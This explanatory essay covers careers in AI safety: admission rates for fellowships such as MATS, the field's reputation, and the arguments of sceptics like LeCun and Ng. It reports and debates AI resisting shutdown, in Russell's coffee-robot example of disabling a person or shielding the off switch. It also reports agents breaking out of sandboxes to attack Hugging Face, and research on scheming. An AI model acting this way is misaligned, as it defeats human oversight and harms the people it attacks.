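Others find the subject distressing. An anonymous mathematician in the same collection, struggling to move from a demanding postdoc into alignment, suggested a mental health referral service for people trying to enter the field. Aaronson told Filan that Yudkowsky seemed really depressed, and that many people who saw this would give up. Filan replied that Yudkowsky still wanted people to try to solve the problem. Aaronson acknowledged that, by Yudkowsky's reasoning, raising the chance of survival from 0.001 to 0.002 per cent would be worth the effort.

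That is unlikely to comfort a frightened 20-year-old. Aaronson's attitude is probably more helpful. He says he is a worrier by nature and only has to decide what to worry about most, and he went to work on problems where he could see progress. People who get ill from thinking about the subject have a good reason to do something else, whatever the expected value of working on it.

### A fringe reputation

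David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, said the field aroused the kind of suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion."

The field's origins help explain this. Many of its prominent researchers came to it through the writings of Yudkowsky, who also wrote a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. Much of the discussion happens on LessWrong, a forum that also carries posts on transhumanism and what Transformer calls "techno-eugenics". Krueger wrote there that some of the forum's claims lead established academics to place its members on "mount stupid", where people know very little but feel very sure. In London and the San Francisco Bay Area, researchers often share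 homes, friends, partners and funders. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which published this criticism.

A student can believe the risk is real and still not want AI safety researchers as colleagues. The student may also have friends who disagree bitterly with those researchers. When Aaronson began reading about AI safety, he found that people worried about racial and gender bias in AI and people worried about superhuman AI were "at each other's throats".

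Safety researchers outside universities also made their work harder for other scientists to judge by not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, Krueger listed the reasons they gave in 2023. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. A professor who judges a field by its conference papers would have seen little of their work, and may have found it easier to dismiss the field when a student asked about it.

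Defenders of skipping peer review are right that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. But avoiding it has drawbacks. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep reinventing existing methods. Outsiders can also find it hard to get into the field. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet".

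Participants in a LessWrong discussion from around 2022 described what happened when they raised alignment with very impressive people. One, who had worked in research at a large technology company, said colleagues there socially punished anyone who brought up alignment beyond what the team's product required. Another, who knew MIT students and mathematical olympiad contestants, wrote that people choosing a career care about pay, status and "not being labeled a nutjob". A third had talked to several physicists and said the only ones who then tried to enter the field already had links to LessWrong or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers.

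Another participant had found that people already thinking of changing careers were often glad to hear about AI safety, but those with settled plans might resent the suggestion that they work on it. If so, a student choosing a first job or doctoral topic should be easier to recruit than an established professor.

AI safety's reputation has improved a good deal since then. Saphra told Transformer in 2025 that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. A student today is therefore less likely to meet disbelief than one in 2022, though some supervisors may still think the subject absurd.

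### How far to trust the reasons

People's explanations of their career choices can leave out the less flattering reasons. Aaronson had said that he lacked a technical question to work on. After he joined OpenAI, critics suggested that he had waited until the subject became respectable. He admitted that he had stayed away until he could point to systems such as GPT-3 to justify the topic to anyone who might criticise him. He argued that this was sensible, because he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against opposition from mainstream science, but he acknowledged that he might be flattering himself.

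Both reasons may well be true, but a survey of him in 2021 would probably have recorded only the lack of a technical question. The other reason, concern about what other scientists would think, is closer to deterrence. Some students who say they can't find a good problem may also be worried about what their professors would say.

Gates's follow-up gives another reason for caution, because what people said about working on alignment was a poor guide to what they did next. Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. About half said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment during the interview; they had said no or had not answered the question. If the interested people had acted as often as those who said no,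 about three of them would have done something new. The numbers are tiny, though, and one person did most of the sorting of replies into categories, knowing who had written each one.

The other accounts come mostly from people close to the field, so they largely miss those who considered it briefly and moved on. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* warns that its participants were not a random sample and that some were people the interviewer wanted to talk to anyway.

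Gates's random selection largely avoids that bias, but most of the participants had never heard of AI alignment. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which presents some of the conversations, notes that the conference researchers had generally thought less carefully about their arguments than the people Gates chose individually. Many were probably working out their reasons for the first time as they spoke.

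## How many are turned away for lack of places and supervisors?

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS made 126 offers and left more than 2,000 applicants without one. The cohort was the programme's largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. The counts below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of a May 2026 analysis of the programme's application data. The analysis is unsigned and appears outside MATS's own website, so its details need some caution, but the overall offer rate of 5.7 per cent fits the 4 to 7 per cent that MATS quotes to prospective applicants.

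| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model ran the first screen. Automated scoring of research, technical and soft skills then removed another 1,187 people, so nearly two-thirds of applicants had been eliminated before any mentor looked at them.

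Figures for other programmes are rougher. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cites estimates from a May 2026 LessWrong guide that the selective full-time programmes admit 3 to 10 per cent of applicants and the part-time remote ones about 20 per cent. The guide also estimates that the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays people to do safety research under Anthropic's staff, accepted about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applications, or a little over 30. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pays no stipend, took about 300 people in one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS.

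Adding up rejections would not show how many people the field turns away, because many people apply to several programmes and reapply the next year.

### Did interest jump in 2026?

Transformer, which reported the twentyfold rise in applications to MATS, also put the programme's admission rate close to Harvard's. The rise is plausible, because MATS admitted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. Each place therefore had nearly eight times as many applicants. If the number of places also grew about two and a half times, applications grew twentyfold. However, the 4.3 per cent counts people who dropped out partway through the application. Among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7 per cent.

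Growth has been slower in the latest rounds. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, lists completed applications for five successive cohorts: 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and, for summer 2026, 2,210. The last figure is a record but less than double the first. Some of the latest increase may come from a shorter application form, which MATS said most people could finish in one or two hours.

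Some people in the field say that interest reached a new high after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The record of 2,210 is no evidence for this, because that round closed on 18 January. Applications for the autumn cohort also closed before the attack, on 7 June. The count for the winter 2027 round would be a better test, because that round closed on 6 September and was the first MATS cohort round to close after the attack. Even a large rise could have other causes. Experienced professionals trying to enter the field say that job losses in government, non-profits and large technology companies have left many of their colleagues looking for work with a purpose.

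### From trainee to employee

Employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 described a shortage of senior people, and this shortage perpetuates itself. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse. Even an organisation with money for more staff can hire only people who need little help if its supervisors have no time for more juniors. Those people usually have years of experience, which juniors would have to get from the same organisations. According to MATS, employers rely most on their own experience of working with a candidate and on recommendations from colleagues whose judgement they trust. An ordinary academic reference counts for little because, as one complaint put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant."

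A training programme gives a newcomer a mentor whom employers know, so an applicant who doesn't get a place misses out on the reference as well as the training. This may matter more to someone at a university with no safety researchers than to a student at Berkeley.

AI may be making it even harder for juniors to find jobs. The interviewees said experienced engineers got much more out of coding agents because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while juniors tended to accept it. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, instead presents coding agents as lowering the engineering barrier to research. Both may be right, since a beginner can now run experiments more easily but still has to know which ones are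 worth running.

The study relies on impressions from people at organisations that MATS selected, and few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS raises money to train people, so it has an interest in concluding that the field needs more training. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent of those who offered for winter 2026, so people willing to mentor were not scarce by then. Either MATS thought most of them were not good enough, or it lacked the money, staff and space to use them. Donors could fix a lack of money fairly quickly, but good supervisors take years to train.

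Those who get in seem to find work. MATS says 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. Anthropic says over 40 per cent of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, while Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25 to 50 per cent. These programmes are among the most selective, so their results are probably better than average. Two organisations expect about 2,000 fellows to pass through training in 2026. That is more than the field's whole 2025 workforce on McAleese's count, so the field would have to grow very fast to employ most of them.

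MATS is trying to expand, and now runs three cohorts a year. It has added a track for people who want to found organisations or help build the field. It also offers a salaried residency of 6 to 24 months to researchers with their own agenda, who need less supervision, but will take at most 30 of them a year.

### Managers, founders and experienced professionals

Most of these programmes prepare people to be junior researchers, but the field also needs people to manage projects, run organisations, and explain its work to governments and the public. A former participant in Non-Trivial, a selective programme for people not yet at university, spent the next six months applying for fellowships without success. In 2025 this person wrote that only three of the more than 20 full-time fellowships they had counted were for non-researchers, and that none of the three accepted more than 2 per cent of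 applicants. A student who would make a mediocre researcher but an excellent organiser could easily conclude that she isn't needed in AI safety.

The same writer complained that employers favour former researchers even for management jobs. One employer replied that he would do the same, because he could teach a researcher to manage people but not teach a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. His reasoning seems right for someone who leads a research team, but much less convincing for a press officer or a head of operations.

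Experienced professionals have more to lose by trying. In interviews published in 2026, 18 people described their serious efforts to enter the field. The experienced ones had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as technology, law and government. Several said they had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and conferences. One went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team. Seven eventually could no longer justify carrying on. Most of the interviewees had responded to an earlier article about problems with recruitment, so they were probably unhappier than average.

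Recruiters may have trouble judging applicants whose careers were in other fields. Several people told one applicant who had worked in public health that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. In the summer 2026 data, MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* found that applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation were more likely to appear on a mentor's list, while references from government, policy or other industries were associated with worse results. Mentors may have correctly judged those applicants to be weaker researchers, but the same pattern would appear if mentors put more trust in people they knew.

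This affects students too, because experienced managers could take over some of the work that keeps senior researchers from supervising, though they could not replace them in choosing problems or judging results. Openings for experienced people have begun to appear. Larkin lists a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, and, at the AI policy organisation GovAI, a London track for people in communications, operations and programme management.

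### What happens after a refusal

Applying takes a lot of unpaid work. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, logged 22 hours on MATS alone and received no offer: four hours on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. yeedrag found that most fellowships ask similar questions and that answers written for MATS could be reused. Still, a student with a part-time job may not be able to find 22 hours during term, let alone apply to four or five programmes.

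At admission rates this low, several rejections are weak evidence that an applicant isn't good enough, though she may reasonably start to wonder. Suppose that Wen, the hypothetical student who applied to four programmes, had a 5.7 per cent chance at each and that the decisions were independent. Her chance of being refused by all four would be 0.943 to the fourth power, or about 79 per cent. The true figure would be higher, because the programmes look for similar things and an applicant who fails at one is more likely to fail at the others.

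The selection is also imprecise. MATS (2026) found that application data explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave fellows in three cohorts. Coding test results predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. These comparisons cover only people MATS admitted, so they can't show how the others would have done, and a test can usefully exclude very weak candidates even if it doesn't rank the strong ones. But narrowly missing a place is not a reliable measure of an applicant's ability.

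Few rejected applicants learn whether they nearly got in. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a review last updated in September 2026, examined rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Many of the organisations sent the same letter to people who had almost got in and people who had no chance. Nearly all suggested applying again. Almost half recommended BlueDot's introductory courses, which must irritate finalists who have already taken them. Some organisations do better. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, sends different kinds of applicant one of seven letters. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and pays their expenses.

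The review's author, who has received several such letters, thinks they can discourage people into leaving AI safety. That is believable, but the review has no data on what the recipients did next. Some evidence comes from people who applied again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants. Among people who reached the mentors on the main experimental track, they ranked 25.9 per cent of returning applicants and 14.6 per cent of first-time applicants.

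These figures show that a first refusal is often not final. They do not prove that persistence helps, because the people who came close the first time may be the most likely to try again. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, written by a successful applicant to the autumn 2026 cohort whose CV listed no machine learning experience, advises others to apply even if they don't feel qualified, but people who followed the same advice and were rejected are less likely to write about it.

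Most of the people MATS rejected from the four cohorts before summer 2026 did not apply again for that summer. Those cohorts received 4,812 completed applications, and only 567 people in the summer 2026 pool said they had applied before. Repeat applications and the few hundred people who got in account for only part of the difference. Some of those who didn't reapply will have found another programme or a safety job, and others will have gone back to a doctorate or taken a job in software. The MATS analysis does not follow them, so it doesn't show how many took another route into the field and how many gave up.

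### Are there enough strong candidates?

The thousands of applications may overstate how many people could do the work. Hiring managers complain of CVs written by AI and of candidates who can't discuss the experience they list. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. If most applicants are unsuitable, the field could be rejecting large numbers of people and still be short of good researchers.

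MATS mentors' ratings offer some support for this. In the four cohorts before summer 2026, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and the analysis counted roughly 25 to 35 per cent of fellows as high quality. The number of completed applications varied between 878 and 1,454 over the same period, with no visible effect on quality. MATS concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does.

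However, mentors may expect more of fellows as the field develops, so a steady average rating could hide real improvement. A member of the MATS team claimed in 2025 that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all consistently gone up. The flat averages are hard to reconcile with the claim about mentor ratings, and the coding scores are little evidence of improvement if they don't predict performance.

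A critic of MATS thought the programme had become good at finding engineers for the labs, but less good at finding people who could lead the field or who cared deeply about preventing catastrophe. The MATS side answered that most mentors wanted people who could carry out research and believed strategic judgement could come later. The two sides were partly talking about different people. A field can have plenty of candidates who run experiments well and hardly any who can find a new direction, and you can't tell from the number of applications how many of the second kind there are.

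There is also direct evidence that good candidates miss out. Some employers told the 2026 interviewers that many applicants could not do the work when tested, but one said every hiring round produced at least 20 people who looked ready to advance at once. At MATS, 63 people in the summer 2026 round appeared on a mentor's list but were waitlisted instead of receiving an offer. They are the clearest cases of people turned away for lack of room, though the true number is probably larger, because a mentor with space for one or two fellows has little reason to rank twenty. Another 330 people reached a work test or interview without appearing on any mentor's list, and some of them would presumably have done well with a mentor who had more time.

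When a sceptic deters an applicant who has an offer, someone on the waiting list takes the place. If that person is nearly as good, the field loses little, unless the deterred applicant was one of the few who could have found a new research direction.

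## What do sceptical senior researchers say, and how good are their arguments?

Sceptics object to AI safety for different reasons. Some think AI will never escape human control, and others think it might, but not for decades. Still others say AI already does worse harm than anything AI safety researchers worry about. A smaller group accepts the danger but doubts that most current research will reduce it. One person can hold several of these views, and an answer to one often doesn't address the others, so it helps a student whose professor calls the subject nonsense to find out first which part he means.

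The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. According to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he is the only one of the three winners who isn't deeply worried about AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own research at a new company, AMI Labs.

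### Would a machine resist being switched off?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI has no survival instinct, and so no urge to dominate, because it never had to evolve. They said people want power because humans are a social species. Orangutans are clever too, but they live mostly alone and don't try to rule each other. They concluded that a machine would want power only if somebody built the desire in.

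Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, objected in the comments when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell imagined a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee, and a person who might switch it off on the way. If the robot could disable the person first, it would, even without hatred or a survival instinct.

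Suppose, for example, that the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, nothing else is worth anything, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person switches the robot off. Leaving her alone has an expected value of 0.99, while disabling her has an expected value of 1. The robot does better by disabling her whenever that chance is above zero.

LeCun said he understood this perfectly well, but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it no safeguards. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. In the example, his safeguard would be a penalty for disabling the person. With a penalty of 0.5, disabling her would earn the robot 0.5 instead of the 0.99 it gets by leaving her alone, so it would not disable her.

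But a penalty covers only what the designers thought of. While arguing that killing people would rarely be the best plan, Zador said an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch. The penalty doesn't cover force fields, so the robot would get its full reward of 1 and nobody could turn it off. Russell answered that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

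LeCun also said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. That is true of errands, but less so of an open-ended goal such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which another participant had suggested. He added that a machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power. But the second machine might not have similar computing power, and its own objective might be wrong too.

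The most useful part of the exchange was about Facebook. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which he took as evidence that people can correct a bad objective. Russell replied that a very powerful system had been running on the wrong objective, which was his point. LeCun answered that people always correct new technology as the side effects appear. By then both men accepted that designers can't foresee everything and must be able to change a machine's objectives later. They still disagreed about whether somebody would always notice the problem and be able to fix it in time.

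Yoshua Bengio, another of the 2018 prizewinners, suggested that a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador but did not satisfy Russell. He also worried that as machines become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. At the time he thought both outcomes possible, and he has since become much more worried.

LeCun also argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for one that could find new strategies in the real world. That was a fair point then, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treated the attack as a demonstration of how much damage AI could do, according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about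 such incidents, which he called totally preventable. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

He may be right about the cause, but his explanation undermines his earlier argument. In 2019 he said nobody would be foolish enough to leave out the brakes. By his own account, one of the world's richest AI companies has now fitted bad ones, which makes it hard to maintain that competent people can be relied on to install safeguards. A machine that does harm while carrying out its instructions is also much closer to Russell's coffee robot than to a Terminator. Still, the incident doesn't show that AI could wipe out humanity, and it isn't an example of a machine protecting itself for its own sake.

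LeCun is more pessimistic about the safety of today's technology than his reputation suggests. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and most agents, can't be made safe. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Taiwanese news report on a 2026 interview, says he regards current alignment training as a soft constraint that makes dangerous outputs rarer but doesn't rule them out. He wants systems that are "controllable and safe by design", as he put it in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

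LeCun's own design would predict the consequences of each possible plan, reject plans that break a safety rule, and choose the best of the rest. He calls these rules guardrail objectives in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University. According to 鉅亨網, he concedes that people could write the rules badly and that the system could predict wrongly, but he thinks engineers could find and fix such errors. Writing the rules badly is the problem Russell described, so a student who accepts everything LeCun says about LLMs still has plenty of alignment work to do on a different kind of machine.

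### Is it too early to start?

The most famous sceptical remark came from Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the online education company Coursera. He said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He was explaining his own choice of work, but a student could easily take the remark as advice.

The argument behind the joke is that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing roughly how it will work. Ng and LeCun recorded a conversation in April 2023 about a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In it, LeCun asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that didn't exist. That June he told reporters in Paris that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He said AI would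 still run in a data centre with an off switch, and people wouldn't build it if they realised it wasn't safe. He compared the worriers to someone asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

The strongest version of this objection is serious. Early safety researchers reasoned about hypothetical minds with no way to check their conclusions, which also kept Scott Aaronson away for years. Some of that work was bound to be useless if the real machines turned out differently.

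The turbojet is an awkward example, though. Frank Whittle applied for his patent in January 1930 and had an engine running in 1937, so an engineering student who began learning about turbines in 1930 would have been ready at about the right time. Engineers could also learn from the crashes of early jets, but that approach works for AI only while the failures are small enough to recover from. Russell answered the Mars joke in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a better comparison, a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

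In 2023, Ng said AGI was perhaps 30 to 50 years away, and he thought an AI that outwitted billions of people was implausible for decades and maybe centuries. He also contrasted AI with genetic research in the 1970s. Scientists agreed on containment rules then because an escaped virus can't be recalled, he argued, but a government can order a company to shut down its servers. This contrast is fair for a chatbot running in one company's data centre, but much weaker for software that can break into other people's computers.

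Progress since then has weakened the claim that there is nothing to study. In 2023, LeCun complained that language models could not really plan, and said that AI still could not drive or clear a dinner table. His 2026 slides accept that AI can write code and win medals at the mathematical olympiad, but still list clearing the dinner table as something it cannot do. He has a fair point about robots, but an AI can do serious damage through a computer without being able to do physical chores. A student who heard in 2023 that the subject was premature, and began a six-year doctorate on something else, would still have been working on it when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

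None of this establishes when AI will match people in general. LeCun still says it will happen eventually, but denies that LLMs will lead to it. He repeated this in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). Some research on today's models will need redoing if he is right, but if he is wrong, waiting for the next design would waste the years in which that research was most useful.

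### Is extinction a distraction from worse things?

Zador told Bengio in the 2019 debate that focusing on killer robots distracted people from much more serious issues. He gave social media's effect on politics as an example of a technology doing harm that surprised him.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote a well-known critique of language models, have argued this more fully. When the open letter calling for a pause appeared in March 2023, they and their co-authors replied that the companies deploying AI were already causing harm through the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted governments to regulate what companies were doing, and thought talk of powerful digital minds distracted from it.

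Present harms have victims who can describe what happened to them, and governments can see whether a remedy works. Researchers studying AI takeover have neither advantage. Money and political attention are also limited, so frightening stories about the future can draw both away from duller issues such as wages.

But a harm can be certain without being the largest. Even someone who thinks present harms matter more overall might do more good on a problem with about a thousand people working on it, if an extra person there would achieve more. The two kinds of work also overlap. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face from the attack it suffered, and a researcher worried about loss of control would ask for the same thing. That overlap has grown as companies have given AI systems more freedom to act. It doesn't extend to employers using AI to monitor workers, and a student who chooses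 to work on that problem has not made a mistake.

In 2024 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that he feared the concentration of power through proprietary AI more than anything else. He therefore objects when safety advocates want to restrict access to powerful models. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, he accused companies such as Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI in effect illegal, and compared them to the authorities who resisted the printing press.

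This is a good argument against some safety policies, but not an argument that the danger is unreal. People who work on AI safety also disagree among themselves about open models. And unlike a printing press, an agent can pick its own targets.

Ng has lately said more about the motives of people who warn of AI's dangers than about his earlier comparison of those dangers to overpopulation on Mars. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he wrote that AI companies had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including open models, and that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers to excite investors. In an interview summarised in August by The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), he similarly said that a handful of large labs were spreading fear to shape regulation.

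Some companies probably do benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Geoffrey Hinton, the third of the 2018 prizewinners, answered an earlier version of the claim by saying he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). His resignation doesn't clear the companies, but it shows that the worry isn't only a sales technique. The sceptics also disagree about whether expressing that worry helps sales. LeCun told Forlini that executives saying AI could kill everyone was the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

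Motives are a poor guide to who is right. Anthropic benefits if the world needs careful AI companies, and LeCun benefits if it gives up on LLMs, because he is selling an alternative.

### What LeCun and Ng tell students

LeCun gave his best-known advice to young people in May 2026, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. He said they should ignore what AI chief executives claim about their products, go to college, and study subjects with "a long shelf life", such as physics or electrical engineering. He also said a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction.

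Axios applies LeCun's phrase "extremely destructive" to fears of extinction. Angelo (2026) draws on the same interview in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, but applies the phrase mainly to warnings about jobs. LeCun probably thinks this of both, since he used almost the same words about extinction talk in October. But he gives no advice about AI safety research in the interview. At least one alignment researcher even thinks a physics degree is good preparation for that research.

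LeCun has been much more direct about which AI to study. VentureBeat reported that at VivaTech in 2024 he told students not to work on LLMs, because the subject was in the hands of large companies and "there's nothing you can bring to the table". He added that he was in effect inviting them to compete with him. The Decoder quotes a narrower version, for students who want to build the next generation of AI systems. Two years later he ended his Brown lecture with the same advice, in capital letters, for anyone interested in human-level AI. The crowd was standing-room-only, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

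This advice could divert people from AI safety without mentioning it, since much current safety research studies LLMs. It may also be poor advice for a student whose aim is safety. Companies have released models that outsiders can test, and a university group can find a dangerous behaviour in a model it couldn't afford to train. LeCun's reason, that academics can't match the companies' resources, applies mostly to making the models better.

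LeCun does discourage people by disparaging those who work in the field. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and explained that he meant effective altruists, whose movement he called "super toxic". A student who admires him and has never met an effective altruist might well decide to avoid the whole field. She would be deferring to him, because an insult contains no argument for her to assess.

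In the 2023 conversation, an audience member asked how students should prepare for the future, and Ng advised finding useful applications in areas such as education and health care and building them responsibly. He also favoured more public money for basic AI research. But earlier in the conversation he had said that more work on AI safety and alignment would be more constructive than a pause, and LeCun had agreed. Two of the most prominent sceptics have therefore endorsed more safety research, at least of the kind that makes existing systems behave better. Most students who know only the joke about Mars have probably not heard this.

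### Critics who accept the danger

The harshest criticism of AI safety research often comes from people who think the risk is enormous. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, compared most of his colleagues to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that they work on problems they can make progress on, whether or not those problems determine humanity's survival.

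He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI to report what it really knows, even when the sensors people use to check it have been tampered with. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, and produces some small results. Funders can see these results, so he stays. After a few years, most people in the field are like Bob.

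Wentworth thinks the AI companies choose experts in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly, and needs a safety strategy, will listen to the expert whose theory allows him to continue. Wentworth also thinks that many individuals notice the hard problem, don't see how to start on it, and switch to something easier without admitting it to themselves.

His remedy is to recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc, preferably in a community of their own. He blames student clubs linked to effective altruism for bringing in ordinary science undergraduates from ordinary universities, who in his view lack the ability and training to work out how to approach the hard problems.

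The selection story is plausible, but Wentworth acknowledges that it would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. He doesn't try to prove that they aren't, and refers readers elsewhere for that. His account of self-deception is weaker because he treats his colleagues' reasons as excuses, so any defence they offer can count as another excuse. He also takes it as a good sign that physicists see where to start, but Bob thinks he does too, and only results could show who is right.

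Events in 2026 have given Wentworth's pessimism some support. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said in September that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. The field had grown many times over by then. But researchers can make useful progress on parts of a plan without having a complete one, and containing today's agents has proved to be worth doing in its own right.

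Other insiders criticise particular topics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that trying to explain a neural network part by part had produced little of practical use after many years. A large model may be too complicated for any explanation a person could understand. They preferred to study broader patterns in a model's internal activity. Defenders of the detailed work can reply that a partial explanation might still reveal that a model is lying, just as a doctor can diagnose a disease without understanding every cell. Whether it can do so reliably enough is an empirical question, and a student choosing a topic could look at what the method has detected so far.

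Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, questioned the evidence for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Those researchers loved their animals and read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in studies of scheming, along with a lack of clear theory, and asked for more careful experiments.

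The Hugging Face attack is only a partial answer to this criticism. It happened outside any scenario that researchers had written to tempt a model, and it did real harm, whatever was going on inside the agents. But it doesn't show that they had secret aims of their own. LeCun thinks they were following instructions, and testing that would take the kind of controlled experiment that Summerfield and colleagues want.

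These criticisms are more useful to a student than LeCun's, because the critics also propose something else to work on. They may also be more discouraging, since Wentworth more or less tells ordinary science undergraduates that the field doesn't need them, which LeCun has never done. Employers, who mostly want people to run experiments well, disagree with Wentworth.

### How much weight should a student give a sceptic?

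People who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at predicting it. Ng admitted in 2023 that he had been too optimistic about self-driving cars and robots that load dishwashers. LeCun told Axios that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. He meant this as a reason to ignore the current excitement, but it is also a reason to be careful with any eminent researcher's forecast, including his own.

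A student can't settle the question by counting prizes either. Anyone who defers to LeCun because of his Turing Award has to explain why they don't defer to Hinton and Bengio, who shared the award and disagree with him. Axios reports that Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, and that Hubinger puts the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. These views don't show how many less famous researchers agree with LeCun, and a majority could be wrong too.

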